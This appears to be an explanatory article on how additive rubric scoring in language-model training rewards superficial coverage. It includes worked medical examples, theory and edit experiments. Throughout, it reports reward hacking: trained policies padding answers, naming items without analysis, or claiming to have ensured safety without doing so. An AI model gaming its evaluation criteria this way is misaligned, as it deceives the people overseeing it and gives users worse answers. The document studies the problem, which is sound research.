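# Box-ticking in additive rubric scoring: how summing credit for separate criteria rewards superficial coverage

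## How a list of criteria becomes one score

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and since about 2023 AI developers have used them to grade the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, and later to train those models. Each criterion states one thing a judge can check separately, such as whether a reply to someone with chest pain advises emergency care. In AI work, the judge may be a person but is usually another language model. Most training systems then compute one score by adding up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Critics say this encourages box-ticking, because an answer can gain credit by touching on many criteria superficially without getting any better.

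*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based training, traces itemised marking to educational testing, where it began as a remedy for the halo effect. Examiners who gave a single overall mark tended to let one strong impression influence their view of everything else. Marking each quality separately made examiners more consistent and gave students more precise feedback. Language-model research has mostly split the criteria as finely as possible. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the result an atomic rubric. Every criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides only whether an answer does something, not how well it does it.

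### A worked example

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) released about 20,000 medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question, with access to a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. By a standard formula, his full shortfall is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount). The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, with a warning against correcting the full shortfall at once.

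The table paraphrases the rubric and applies it to two invented answers. The full-dose answer works through the formula, cites the patient's blood values, calls the acidosis severe and in need of care, and then tells the doctor to give all 780 mEq. The short answer recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and says the first correction should be partial because rapid overcorrection is dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
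|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | met | |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | | met |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose chosen for safety | 3 | | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | |
| Notes that the base deficit signals severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | met | |
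| Gives the full calculated amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | −1 | met | |

The last line is a penalty item, a criterion with negative weight that subtracts points when the fault is present. Additive scoring, which many papers call explicit aggregation, judges each line separately and takes the weighted share that the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-trained models in medicine and other fields, gives the standard formula:

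$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalties scores 1. When penalties outweigh credits, clipping sets the score to 0.

The positive weights in the table add up to 22. The full-dose answer earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 points and the short answer earns 5 + 4 = 9, so both score 9/22, or 0.41, even though the dose in the full-dose answer is five times the recommended one. If a lenient judge also credited the full-dose answer with showing its calculation, it would score 12/22, or 0.55, and rank above the short answer.

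Versions of the formula differ in how they treat faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) award points for each fault an answer avoids and divide by the total size of all the weights, positive and negative. This adds the same constant to the top and bottom of the fraction, so answers to the same question keep their order, except that answers clipped to 0 may no longer tie. The choice of weights matters more. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers in the table with one hand-set weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights the short answer scores higher, 0.49 to 0.38. Gunjal and colleagues concede that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

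### Judging without the sum

Holistic scoring keeps the rubric and drops the arithmetic. The judge reads the answer together with the whole list of criteria and gives one overall score, in Gunjal and colleagues' version a rating from 1 to 10 that they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. They call this implicit aggregation, because the weighing happens inside the judge. A holistic judge who notices the 780 mEq can mark the answer down as far as the error deserves, whatever else the answer contains. The price is that nobody can read off afterwards how much the dose counted for and how much the arithmetic did. (Several experiments have since compared the two methods directly, and a later section covers them.)

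In rubric-free judgment, the judge sees no list of criteria, only the question and the answer, or two rival answers, and gives an overall verdict. This is a useful check on rubric scores because a judge without a list cannot reward an answer for ticking off its items. But the check is fallible, since it is open to the same halo effect that led educators to adopt rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues paired medical answers that practitioners had approved with versions altered through controlled edits, and had language models of several sizes rate both on a 1–10 scale. Judges of every size picked out the approved answer more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges gained most. A rubric-free verdict is therefore not automatically right when it disagrees with a rubric score.

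### From marking to training

Rubrics moved from grading into training because an earlier method depended on answers that software could check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a result with the known answer or run the code against tests, but a question about a feverish child has no answer key. For such questions, developers had been using reward models, separate networks that learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gunjal and colleagues object that these networks learn to favor surface features such as length and formatting, and need a great many comparisons to train.

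A reward model also gives a single number without reasons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite this opacity as a main reason for switching to rubrics. With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria an answer failed, dispute a particular verdict, or change a weight. Mathematically, the older method of checking whether an answer matches a known one is a rubric with a single criterion.

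Early results encouraged training with rubrics. The best rubric method in *Rubrics as Rewards* beat training on rubric-free ratings by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on a medical benchmark. Rubrics tailored to each question also did better than a fixed list of generic criteria applied to every question, which helps explain why researchers now produce rubrics by the tens of thousands. By August 2026, Shan and Shao could cite technical reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that rubric-like criteria had entered production systems, although the reports often document the practice only in part.

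Most of the experiments on additive scoring use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of answers. The group has 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The judge scores each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the policy so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. This repeats with new batches of prompts for hundreds of steps.

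The policy's input usually doesn't include the rubric, so the criteria influence the policy only through which of its answers score higher. The algorithm compares answers within a group and rescales the differences, so the absolute level of the score does not affect training. If eight answers all miss the diagnosis and differ only in that three of them get credit for mentioning drinking fluids, training reinforces those three.

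The judge is a machine because there is so much to judge. A run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 153,600 answers. At thirty criteria per answer, a low figure for the medical rubrics in that study, the judge must give more than 4.5 million verdicts.

### HealthBench and RubricHub

HealthBench, one of two rubric collections that recur throughout the evidence, is mainly a test. OpenAI published it in 2025, and it contains 5,000 medical conversations. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians contributed to it and that it has 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but a smaller set covers points on which physicians agreed across many cases, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Researchers can therefore use one set to measure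 rubric coverage (the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets) and keep the other as an independent check.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset, mainly for training, of about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics. The questions cover medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. A language model first drafts criteria using a sample answer, which keeps them tied to the question. The pipeline then pools drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and merges the duplicates. Finally, a model uses two high-scoring answers to add criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

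That final stage only adds criteria. In medicine and writing, the finished rubrics average more than thirty criteria per question, against seven or eight in the medical set from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Li and colleagues wanted longer rubrics so that strong models would still have something to learn. The rubrics did turn out to be hard, and Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, averaged only about 0.6. But a longer list also gives a policy more separate ways to earn credit, and most RubricHub criteria reward an answer for including something (the exact share comes later, with the training runs).

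### Goodhart's law, one item at a time

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A rubric with thirty criteria replaces one measure of quality with thirty smaller ones, and each can stop indicating quality once training rewards it. For example, a rubric for childhood fever might include a point for mentioning fluids. Among answers by doctors who have never seen the rubric, the mention is a fair sign of quality, because a doctor who remembers fluids has probably remembered the more important things too. Once training has rewarded the mention, it indicates little except that the model was trained to include it. The same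 can happen to the other criteria while the total score keeps rising.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for the general problem, in which a policy raises its training score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) notes that a rubric used as a reward is a proxy for quality, however easy it is to audit. Shan and Shao describe policies that satisfy the wording of a criterion but violate its intent, for example by declaring that they have ensured safety without doing anything to ensure it. Shan and Shao regard over-optimization of a proxy as an established finding, and their account of how policies exploit the wording of criteria as a synthesis of scattered reports.

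Addition is only one source of error in a rubric score. The judge may also credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the list may leave out something that matters, such as concision. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these two failures apart. Even when the criteria are sensible and the judge applies them accurately, adding the points lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easier points, as the full-dose answer did with its arithmetic and blood values.

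A high additive score is not suspicious in itself, because a longer answer that meets more criteria may simply be better. An answer to the bicarbonate question could give the safe dose, the reason for it, the calculation and the patient's values, and note that the base deficit signals severe acidosis needing caution. It would be several times as long as the short answer and score 22/22, and it would serve the doctor better, if only because the doctor could check it. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on RubricHub, and it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Either medical skill or practice at covering criteria could explain that result, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

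Training on rubric scores doesn't always produce padding, either. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric-based evaluation, includes a small training run on 402 instruction-following prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average score on the 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became a third shorter, falling from 1,097 to 733 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The gain is modest and probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model, but the drop in length is still evidence against the idea that rubric training must reward longer answers.

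Showing that a model is box-ticking therefore requires a second measure that was not used in training: held-out criteria, a judge without the rubric, or an expert's preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes the kind of evidence that would count. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", a model trained on additive scores replied with about 10,900 characters. It failed both criteria that physicians had written for that message, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

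## Why a sum rewards mentioning everything

Reinforcement learning pushes up a policy's average score, and under additive scoring that average has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the policy's answer meets a given criterion. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so, leaving clipping aside, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\,p_i$$

where *W* is the total of the positive weights. Making the policy ten percentage points more likely to meet a criterion adds a tenth of *w*/*W* to the expected score. It adds that much however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets right or wrong. Each criterion pays a fixed rate.

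*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* illustrates the consequence with a triage decision and a reminder to drink fluids. If the two have the same weight, they pay the same. But the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy doesn't reliably have, while the reminder comes almost free from its earlier training. A policy that maximizes expected score has no reason to go after the decision first. The paper offers this as an argument about the objective, and stops short of proving that any training algorithm will behave that way. (The rate stops being fixed when criteria earn credit only as a group, which later experiments try.)

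A language model doesn't tire, so in GRPO the nearest equivalent of effort is rarity, because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes now and then. Suppose a policy makes the right triage decision in 2 per cent of its answers and mentions fluids in half of them. In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one contains the right decision is about 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent of groups provide no training signal for triage, while nearly every group has some answers that mention fluids and some that don't. A small training step that shifts the log-odds of a behavior by a fixed amount raises the expected points in proportion to *w* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *w* is the criterion's weight and *p* is the behavior's current probability. This is 0.25 for fluids at weight 1 and 0.098 for triage at weight 5, so the same step raises the expected score more when it makes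 mentioning fluids more likely, even though that criterion has a fifth of the weight.

Missing the triage decision does not itself raise an additive score. The highest-scoring answer meets every criterion, including the hard ones. Once the policy mentions fluids in every answer, the mention no longer creates a difference in score between answers, and the remaining available credit is for the harder criteria. The argument is therefore about which behaviors a policy learns first, and where it ends up if training stops early or the hard behavior never appears in a sample.

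### One critical criterion against nine minor ones

Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion worth 5 points, such as advising emergency care, and nine minor criteria worth 1 point each. Answer A meets the critical criterion and three minor ones, for 8 points out of 14. Answer B meets all nine minor criteria but misses the critical one, for 9 out of 14. B scores higher because points from easier criteria make up for the important one it missed, an effect called compensation.

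An obvious fix is to give the critical criterion more weight. If that weight is *c*, A scores *c* + 3 and B scores 9, both out of *c* + 9, so A outscores B only if *c* exceeds 6.

| Weight of the critical criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| 6 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 7 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| 10 | 13/19 = 0.68 | 9/19 = 0.47 |

The threshold equals B's lead in minor points, so it grows as minor criteria are added. With thirty minor criteria, of which A still meets three, the critical weight would have to exceed 27. Weights used in practice vary much less. On Gunjal and colleagues' scale of 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional criteria, four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics with weights from 1 to 3, so four of the least important criteria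 again outweigh one of the most important.

Zhang and colleagues' instructions also tell the model to split compound criteria, so that naming George Washington as the first president and noting his two terms become separate items. Splitting makes the judge's job easier, but it also changes the weights, since a topic that the rubric's author breaks into five items can count five times. (The same instructions warn that a list made up entirely of "mentions A" and "mentions B" is a poor rubric.)

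A developer could give the critical criterion more weight than all the minor ones combined (above 9 in the example), so that no number of minor points could make up for missing it. But a single yes-or-no verdict would then determine more than half the score, and a judge who wrongly credited the critical criterion would score a bad answer above every answer correctly marked as missing it.

Raising the critical weight also doesn't help a policy that never meets the critical criterion. If all eight answers in a group miss it, each answer's score is its minor points divided by *c* + 9. GRPO rescales scores within the group, so *c* + 9 cancels, and training rewards meeting the minor criteria just as strongly whether the critical weight is 5 or 500.

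This can happen even with a short rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra, scored on one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria beats a correct answer that meets neither, two points to one.

### Qualities the rubric leaves out

Compensation lets credit for one criterion on the list offset a low score on another. Leaving criteria off the list causes a separate problem, which would remain even if every weight were right.

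Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. They first prove that if optimization settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it to gain a little of a listed attribute, and the objective would rise. They find this unsurprising and note that it may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the gain from increasing any attribute must eventually stop outweighing the resulting loss in the others, and some unlisted attribute must be able to fall very far.

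Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the objective lists only revenue and engagement quality, the optimum sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes they list. Addition is legitimate here because the true value is a sum, so all the damage comes from leaving two attributes out of the objective.

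For a chatbot's answer, the scarce resource is the reader's attention. Concision, a sensible order and prominence for the main point all compete with coverage, and if a rubric doesn't list them, the policy can sacrifice them for more coverage. The simulation's pattern of early gains that later reverse carries over to this setting. The unlimited loss in the second theorem does not carry over literally, because developers cap the length of answers (at 8,192 tokens in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) and training runs end long before any limit.

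Economists had studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and an employer pays a wage that rises linearly with measured performance. A bonus on one task makes the worker try harder, but it also draws attention away from the other tasks.

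One of their propositions concerns a building contractor. The client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without either is worthless. The best contract then has no punctuality bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus would move all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, whereas a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to do a reasonable amount of both. For a language model, the counterpart of a fixed wage would be to skip training on the rubric and keep whatever the model already does well.

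The proposition reaches such a strong conclusion because it treats the two tasks as perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula also allows for complements, where effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, which strengthens the case for a bonus. Rubric training probably involves both. A policy that learns to reason better about triage should improve on many criteria that nobody wrote down, but concision and coverage are close to pure substitutes.

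Developers can't rule out a catastrophic objective just by listing everything that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about, and still finds conditions under which a catastrophic objective can exist. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the list repeatedly, by naming the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, optimizing a little, then choosing again. They prove that this brings steady improvement if the steps are small and the agent doesn't waste resources.

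### When adding is legitimate

Decision analysts, who help organizations choose between options with many attributes, have long known when a sum can represent someone's preferences. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, set out the theorem, which goes back to work by Gérard Debreu in 1960 and appears in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that the trade-offs a person accepts among any of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. Someone choosing a job satisfies the condition if, for example, the salary they would give up to live in San Francisco doesn't depend on how prestigious the employer is. (The theorem assumes attributes that vary by degrees. For yes-or-no criteria the condition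 is still necessary, but it doesn't always suffice.)

Preferential independence guarantees only that some sum puts the options in the right order. Smith and Dyer stress a stronger condition, difference independence, under which an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but they violate difference independence, because an improvement in quality is worth more in a longer life.

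The failure can reverse a ranking. With consumption held fixed, 25 years at half of full health is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and 4 years at full health is worth 1 × 2 = 2. Suppose an analyst instead scores health and the square root of years separately, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the ranges in the example (0.2 to 1 for health, 0 to 50 for years), and adds them with equal weights. The short life then scores higher than the long one, 1.28 to 1.08.

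Rubric training needs the stronger condition because the algorithm uses the sizes of score differences as well as their order. Rubric writers usually weight each criterion on its own, without asking what it would be worth in a worse or a longer answer. Smith and Dyer say analysts do the same thing all the time. They mention a model for the US Air Force that added up 134 attributes, with no discussion of the assumption behind the sum.

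Coherence breaks both conditions because it is a relation between the parts of an answer. In the bicarbonate example, a correct calculation helps the doctor if the answer then recommends the safe partial dose, but it makes a dangerous instruction more convincing if the answer recommends all 780 mEq. The calculation should therefore raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second, which a fixed weight cannot do. A reply about chest pain that advises both calling an ambulance and resting at home overnight may likewise earn credit for two pieces of advice that nobody could follow together.

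Concision breaks the stronger condition because the burden of one more item depends on how many are already there. Suppose that each item is worth 1 to the reader, and that the burden of finding and weighing *n* items is 0.05 × *n*². The best answer then has ten items and is worth 10 − 5 = 5. An answer with twenty items is worth 0, and one with thirty is worth −15. An additive rubric that lists all thirty items gives the thirty-item answer full marks. Adding a thirty-first criterion, "is concise", with a weight of 5 would hardly help, since the thirty-item answer would fail it and still score 30, against 15 for the ten-item answer.

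A rubric writer can sometimes make additive scoring work by redefining the criteria, as Smith and Dyer suggest doing with attributes in decision analysis. For example, "Recommends a safe partial dose and supports it with a correct calculation" works better in a sum as one criterion than as two. This contradicts the usual advice to split compound criteria.

### Why crude sums predict well

The strongest evidence in favor of sums comes from psychology. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reviewed studies that compared expert judgment with weighted sums of the same information. Even "improper" models, which use equal weights or others not chosen to best fit past data, generally did better than the experts.

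In one case, researchers used test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' undergraduate colleges to predict how faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, but this figure is based on only 23 students because the committee kept changing its scale. A sum with fitted weights correlated 0.38 when tested on students outside the fitting sample, and a sum with equal weights correlated 0.48. Dawes had reported in an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that even sums with random weights beat human judges as long as each weight had the right sign.

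Dawes's explanation was that people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did. This result is a reason not to assume that a holistic score is better than a sum, and it fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that judges recognized approved medical answers more often with a rubric than without one.

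In a footnote, Dawes required each variable to point in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Grades meet this condition because higher grades predict success for applicants with high and low test scores alike. The bicarbonate calculation would fail it because it helps one answer and harms another.

### From prediction to optimization

Dawes's sums predicted outcomes for people who had not tried to fit the formula. The abilities that raised an applicant's grades tended to raise their test scores too, and the weights matter little when predictors are positively correlated. Similarly, doctors who have never seen a rubric rarely write answers like B, so a badly weighted sum still ranks most of their answers correctly.

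Training changes which answers are common. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that best balances the score against this penalty has a known formula, which Zhang and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

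The starting model writes answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), *r* is the answer's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes answers like A ten times as often as answers like B. B scores higher by 1/14. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy writes A only about 2.4 times as often as B, and with β at 0.01 it writes B about 126 times as often as A. The rubric, the weights and the judge are the same throughout. Under light pressure the starting model's good habits cover for a flaw in the weights, and under heavy pressure the flaw decides the outcome. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no KL penalty by default. (Answers that meet all ten criteria would gain on both A and B, if the starting model ever wrote them.)

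Zhang and colleagues use the formula to ask which scoring errors do the most harm. They rank the starting model's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and suppose that the training score puts them in a different order. Let *g*(*u*) be the true quality of the answer that the training score places at rank *u*. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

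This is an average of true quality in which each answer's weight grows exponentially with its rank by score. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers carries 63 per cent of the weight and the bottom half less than 1 per cent. A score that ranked every answer correctly would produce a win rate of 90.0 per cent. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers the win rate only to 89.8 per cent, while reversing the better half lowers it to 59.5 per cent. The distance from the starting model is the same in every case, so the ranking errors cause the whole loss.

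A rubric used as a reward therefore has to distinguish accurately between very good answers, and additive rubrics do this poorly. On 1,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared the results of GPT-4.1's initial rubrics with those of a judge model that served as ground truth. The rubrics matched the judge's preference in 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weak model but in only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure can fall below 50 per cent because ties counted as errors, and strong answers often meet the same criteria and get the same score.

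When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the rubrics by comparing pairs of excellent answers, accuracy on the strong pairs rose to between 46 and 49 per cent. In extended health training, win rates began to fall after about 60 steps under the initial rubrics, but only after about 160 under rubrics revised repeatedly on diverse excellent answers.

The theorem treats the score as a function of true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore cannot describe the kind of box-ticking in which a policy gains points by padding an answer without changing its quality. Zhang and colleagues used a plain weighted average throughout. They acknowledge that this is not optimal and leave better aggregation to future work.

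### When satisfying a rubric raises quality

Yang and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the effect of a rubric without training on it. In their first theorem, they assume ideal training, which makes every answer meet every criterion while changing the policy as little as possible in KL divergence. The trained policy is then the starting policy restricted to answers that satisfy the rubric, in the same proportions as before. A developer can therefore predict the trained policy's quality by averaging the quality of the starting model's answers that already satisfy the rubric.

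An extension covers training that succeeds only part of the time:

gain in quality = (rise in the share of answers that satisfy the rubric) × (quality of satisfying answers − quality of the others)

If training raises the share from 10 to 60 per cent, and satisfying answers average 0.7 in quality against 0.5 for the rest, quality rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the satisfying answers are longer and slightly worse, say 0.45 against 0.5, the same successful training lowers quality by 0.025. A corollary gives a test for a new criterion. Adding it helps if, among answers that already meet all the others, the ones that also meet the new criterion are better on average. (With incomplete training, the result also requires that answers meeting the existing rubric are at least as good as the starting model's average, and that training has to raise the share that satisfies the longer one.)

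The theorem does not directly describe additive scoring, because "satisfy" here means meeting every criterion. Answers A and B both fail by that standard, so the theorem does not predict which of them training will favor. With a long rubric, almost every answer fails. A model that met each of thirty criteria 60 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all thirty about once in 4.5 million answers. The corollary also tests what a criterion adds to an otherwise complete answer. A reminder to drink fluids may well pass that test, but a sum gives the reminder just as much credit in an answer that missed the emergency.

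The theorem has still proved useful for choosing criteria. Yang and colleagues had a language model add one plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models to identify the better version. The harm can be easier to detect in answers than in the rubric itself. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40 per cent of the time when it read the two rubrics, and 91 per cent of the time when it compared answers written to fit each one.

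Yang and colleagues' full method builds a rubric one criterion at a time and keeps a criterion only if it improves answers in two comparisons. One comparison starts from a strong answer that does without the criterion, which helps filter out unnecessary requirements, such as checking a multiple-choice question "in at least two separate reasoning steps" when one would do. With all criteria weighted equally, rubrics built this way picked the better of two answers 79.2 per cent of the time across nine test sets, compared with 71.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with each kind of rubric. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 29.1 to 31.9 per cent with the rubrics written in one go and to 38.5 per cent with the selected ones. A plain sum can evidently improve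 a model even after a correction for length, but the gain depends heavily on which criteria are included.

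## Tests on fixed answers: what earns credit before any training

If each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, the incentive should be detectable without training a model. Researchers can change one thing about an answer, score it again, and record which changes raise the score. They can also keep the answers fixed and change how the verdicts are combined into a score.

### Editing the answer

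*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct test. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and measured the change in score on a 100-point scale. The table shows the results under three scoring rules, all of which use identically worded criteria. In the middle column, related criteria form conjunctive groups, and an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

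| Edit | Additive | Conjunctive groups | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase row is the control. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning gained about one point under every rule, so changes of that size mean little. By that standard, additive scoring deducted nothing for adding a needless test and almost nothing for deleting the key advice. Naming an item gained 7.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.7. The medical rubrics have about thirty criteria per question, so an average criterion is worth a little over three points, and a bare mention earned as much as meeting two criteria.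 If the effects add, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item scores 6.4 points higher.

One of the training rubrics includes points that are easy to earn. It scores answers to a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 weights add up to 233. Repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, which earns 3.4 points out of 100. Listing concrete urgent warning signs has a weight of 10 and earns 4.3.

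The result for deleted advice is harder to interpret, because the loss was small under all three rules. Even the holistic score, which involves no addition, fell by only 1.2 points, so addition can't fully explain the small loss. The advice may have appeared elsewhere in the answer, or the judge may not have noticed it was missing. The researchers also asked the judge whether each answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The judge failed 54.0 per cent of the original answers, 56.3 per cent of paraphrases and 57.1 per cent of answers that had lost their key sentence. These similar rates also suggest that the advice was repeated or the judge missed the deletion. Adding rubric terms raised the failure rate to 81.7 per cent.

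Other judges miss small edits too. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took answers that met every criterion in an expert-written rubric and made the smallest edits that would violate chosen criteria. Two large models, judging each criterion separately, identified exactly the violated ones in 12 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of edit. This test is strict, since one wrong verdict counts as a failure. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge model compared an answer written to satisfy a criterion with one written to violate it, and its verdict changed as it should in only 37.7 per cent of pairs. Another small model wrote the answers, so some pairs may not have differed as intended.

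An edit test therefore measures the combined effect of the criteria, the arithmetic and the judge's mistakes. This combined effect is what matters for a policy, because training uses the same judge, mistakes included. Comparing columns of the table isolates the arithmetic better than reading down one column. With the same judge and the same criteria, the gain from naming an item disappears when an answer must meet all the criteria together to earn credit.

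### Why naming pays more in medicine

The researchers repeated the naming edit in three other fields, again with 300 answers in each. They compared it with adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for.

| Field | Naming an item | Adding substance | Naming as a share of substance | Answers whose score naming left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
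| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% | 195 of 300 |

The naming effects in writing and science are too small to distinguish from zero. A typical science criterion requires the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, which a mention alone does not satisfy. But the science rubrics also average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, compared with 27 to 32 positive criteria in the other fields. With only four fields, the researchers could not separate the effect of subject from that of rubric design.

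Added substance earned far more credit than naming everywhere, which complicates the charge of box-ticking. In medicine, it earned the equivalent of about seven criteria, although the researchers had not written it to satisfy any particular one. A long list evidently contains something that almost any relevant addition will match. Higher scores did not necessarily mean better answers. A judge from a different model family checked whether each answer included only helpful material and avoided repetition. The pass rate on that criterion fell by 17 to 29 percentage points after naming and by 25 to 38 after adding substance. Readers who want a thorough answer might still prefer the longer version, since the criterion measures only concision.

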